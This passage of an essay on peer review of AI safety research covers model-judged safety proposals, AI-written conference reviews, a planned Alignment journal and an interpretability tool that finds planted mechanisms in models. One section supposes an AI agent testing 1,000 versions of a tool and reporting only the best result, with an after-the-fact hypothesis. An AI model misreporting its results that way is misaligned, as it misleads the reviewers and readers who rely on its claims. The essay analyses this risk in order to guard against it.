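Any review standard depends on reviewers being able to tell good research from bad. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested whether AI models can judge AI safety proposals as experienced researchers do. Researchers compared pairs of model-written proposals, then discussed their disagreements with a partner and could change their minds. Baig and colleagues kept only the 92 pairs that the researchers judged with strong confidence.

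Discussion and filtering raised the judgments' agreement with those of other researchers from 53%, barely better than a coin toss, to 68%. For the final 92 pairs, Baig and colleagues estimate that an experienced researcher would match the expert judgments 77% of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched them 60% of the time, and the worst about 41%.

A model that guessed on 92 pairs would usually score between 40% and 60%, so even Fable 5's result is close to what luck could produce. Fable 5 did better with more computation per answer; at a low effort setting, it scored only 48%.

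A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* calculated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and objected that neither they nor the models had enough time to form a considered opinion. A conference reviewer normally spends longer and has results to look at. The test therefore resembles a hurried grant panel more than the review of a finished tool.

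Agreement also doesn't show that the researchers were right, because nobody carried out the proposals. If most of them preferred proposals with a neat hypothesis, they would agree more often without necessarily choosing better research. Still, the 53% figure is a reason for caution when reviewers reject a tool because it seems an uninteresting direction, since another expert might well find it interesting.

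Models seem to do better at finding errors in finished papers. For its 2026 meeting, the AI conference AAAI gave each of 22,977 submissions an AI-written review without a score or recommendation. In 5,834 survey responses, people rated these reviews above human ones on six of nine quality measures, with the largest advantage in finding technical errors. The AI reviews were weaker at judging whether a paper was new or important. 46.6% of reviewers said the AI raised concerns that people would struggle to catch, and 49.4% said it missed things that people would catch.

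These results suggest giving software the parts of a review that have a checkable answer. A model could try to reproduce Lantern's figures and look for statistical mistakes. People would still have to decide whether the planted mechanisms resemble real ones closely enough to support the paper's claims.

### When AI agents write the tool papers

AI agents will probably greatly increase the number of tools. There is already an automated journal, *Mirror*, for interpretability research that language models carry out and write up by themselves.

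Agents can try many ideas when they can use a score to see which ones work, but they have less guidance when nobody agrees on what to measure. They may therefore produce far more tools for familiar, measurable faults than for obscure ones that could matter more.

Cheap attempts also make selective reporting much worse. Suppose an agent writes 1,000 versions of Lantern, each of which can find a planted mechanism in 80% of models. It tests every version on 50 models and reports the best result. If the versions' results were independent, the chance of any one version succeeding on at least 47 of the 50 models would be only about 0.6%. But the chance that at least one of the 1,000 would do so is:

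1 − (1 − 0.0057)^1000 ≈ 0.997

The agent could therefore almost certainly report a success rate of 94% for a tool whose real rate is 80%. The risk would be lower if the versions shared code. A human team, however, could hardly have tried 1,000 versions.

Requiring a hypothesis gives almost no protection here, because an agent can write a plausible one for its best version in seconds. Reviewers could ask how many versions there were and then test the chosen one on models the agent has never seen. The tool in this example would succeed on about 40 of 50 such models. Someone would have to create these models and keep them secret, and that service may become more valuable than reading the paper.

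As submissions increase, reviewers have less time for each paper and are more tempted to reject papers by a quick sign such as a missing hypothesis. A shared set of hidden tests would take more work to set up, but it could screen out tools that don't work as claimed.

### The planned Alignment journal

The Alignment journal is an attempt to improve reviewing in AI safety. Its managing editors, Dan MacKinlay and Jess Riedel, believe that machine learning conferences overemphasize short-term improvements in model capabilities, and that experts on forums mainly pay attention to popular work. They announced in early 2026 that the journal would accept submissions from April at the earliest and publish papers as they were ready, with no fixed issues. They hoped to eventually publish papers about a month after submission.

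The editors planned to pay reviewers roughly $500 to $2,000 per paper. Under one possible scheme, a reviewer would get $100 plus $20 a page, double that for an excellent review, and another $100 for each week the review arrived before a four-week deadline. An ordinary review of a 20-page paper, delivered a week early, would earn $600. That could buy enough of an expert's time to run a tool as well as read about it, though the scheme would not pay separately for running it. Paying by the page could even discourage reviewers from doing so, since a tool may come with a short paper and a lot of code.

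One of the reviewers would also write a "reviewer abstract" for each accepted paper, a short public guide to its strengths, weaknesses and likely readers. The organizers had tried this at ODYSSEY, a 2025 alignment conference, and reported very little conflict between authors and reviewers over the wording. Authors who couldn't accept the abstract could withdraw their paper.

Reviewer abstracts would suit safety tools well. Readers can't learn from an accept or reject decision that a lie detector is good enough to find leads but not to certify a model, but a reviewer could explain this in two sentences. For Lantern, the reviewer might write that the tool quickly finds active mechanisms in small models but misses some quiet ones, and that nobody has tested it on a large model.

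But Lantern might not get that far. The journal planned to start with conceptual and theoretical work, such as the theory of agents, formal safety proofs and the theory behind interpretability, along with experiments that inform these subjects. Reviewers would mainly ask whether a paper is sound and whether it deepens understanding. The second criterion could count against a paper on a tool that works well but explains nothing, much as a hypothesis requirement would.

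The editors started there because they thought conferences served theoretical work especially badly, and because a new journal can only review subjects for which it has good editors. They also didn't plan to publish replications of experiments at first, though the editorial board could widen the scope later. With the scope they announced, the journal would be a better place for a paper on when planted mechanisms behave like natural ones than for Lantern itself, which the team could send to TMLR or the evaluations track at NeurIPS.
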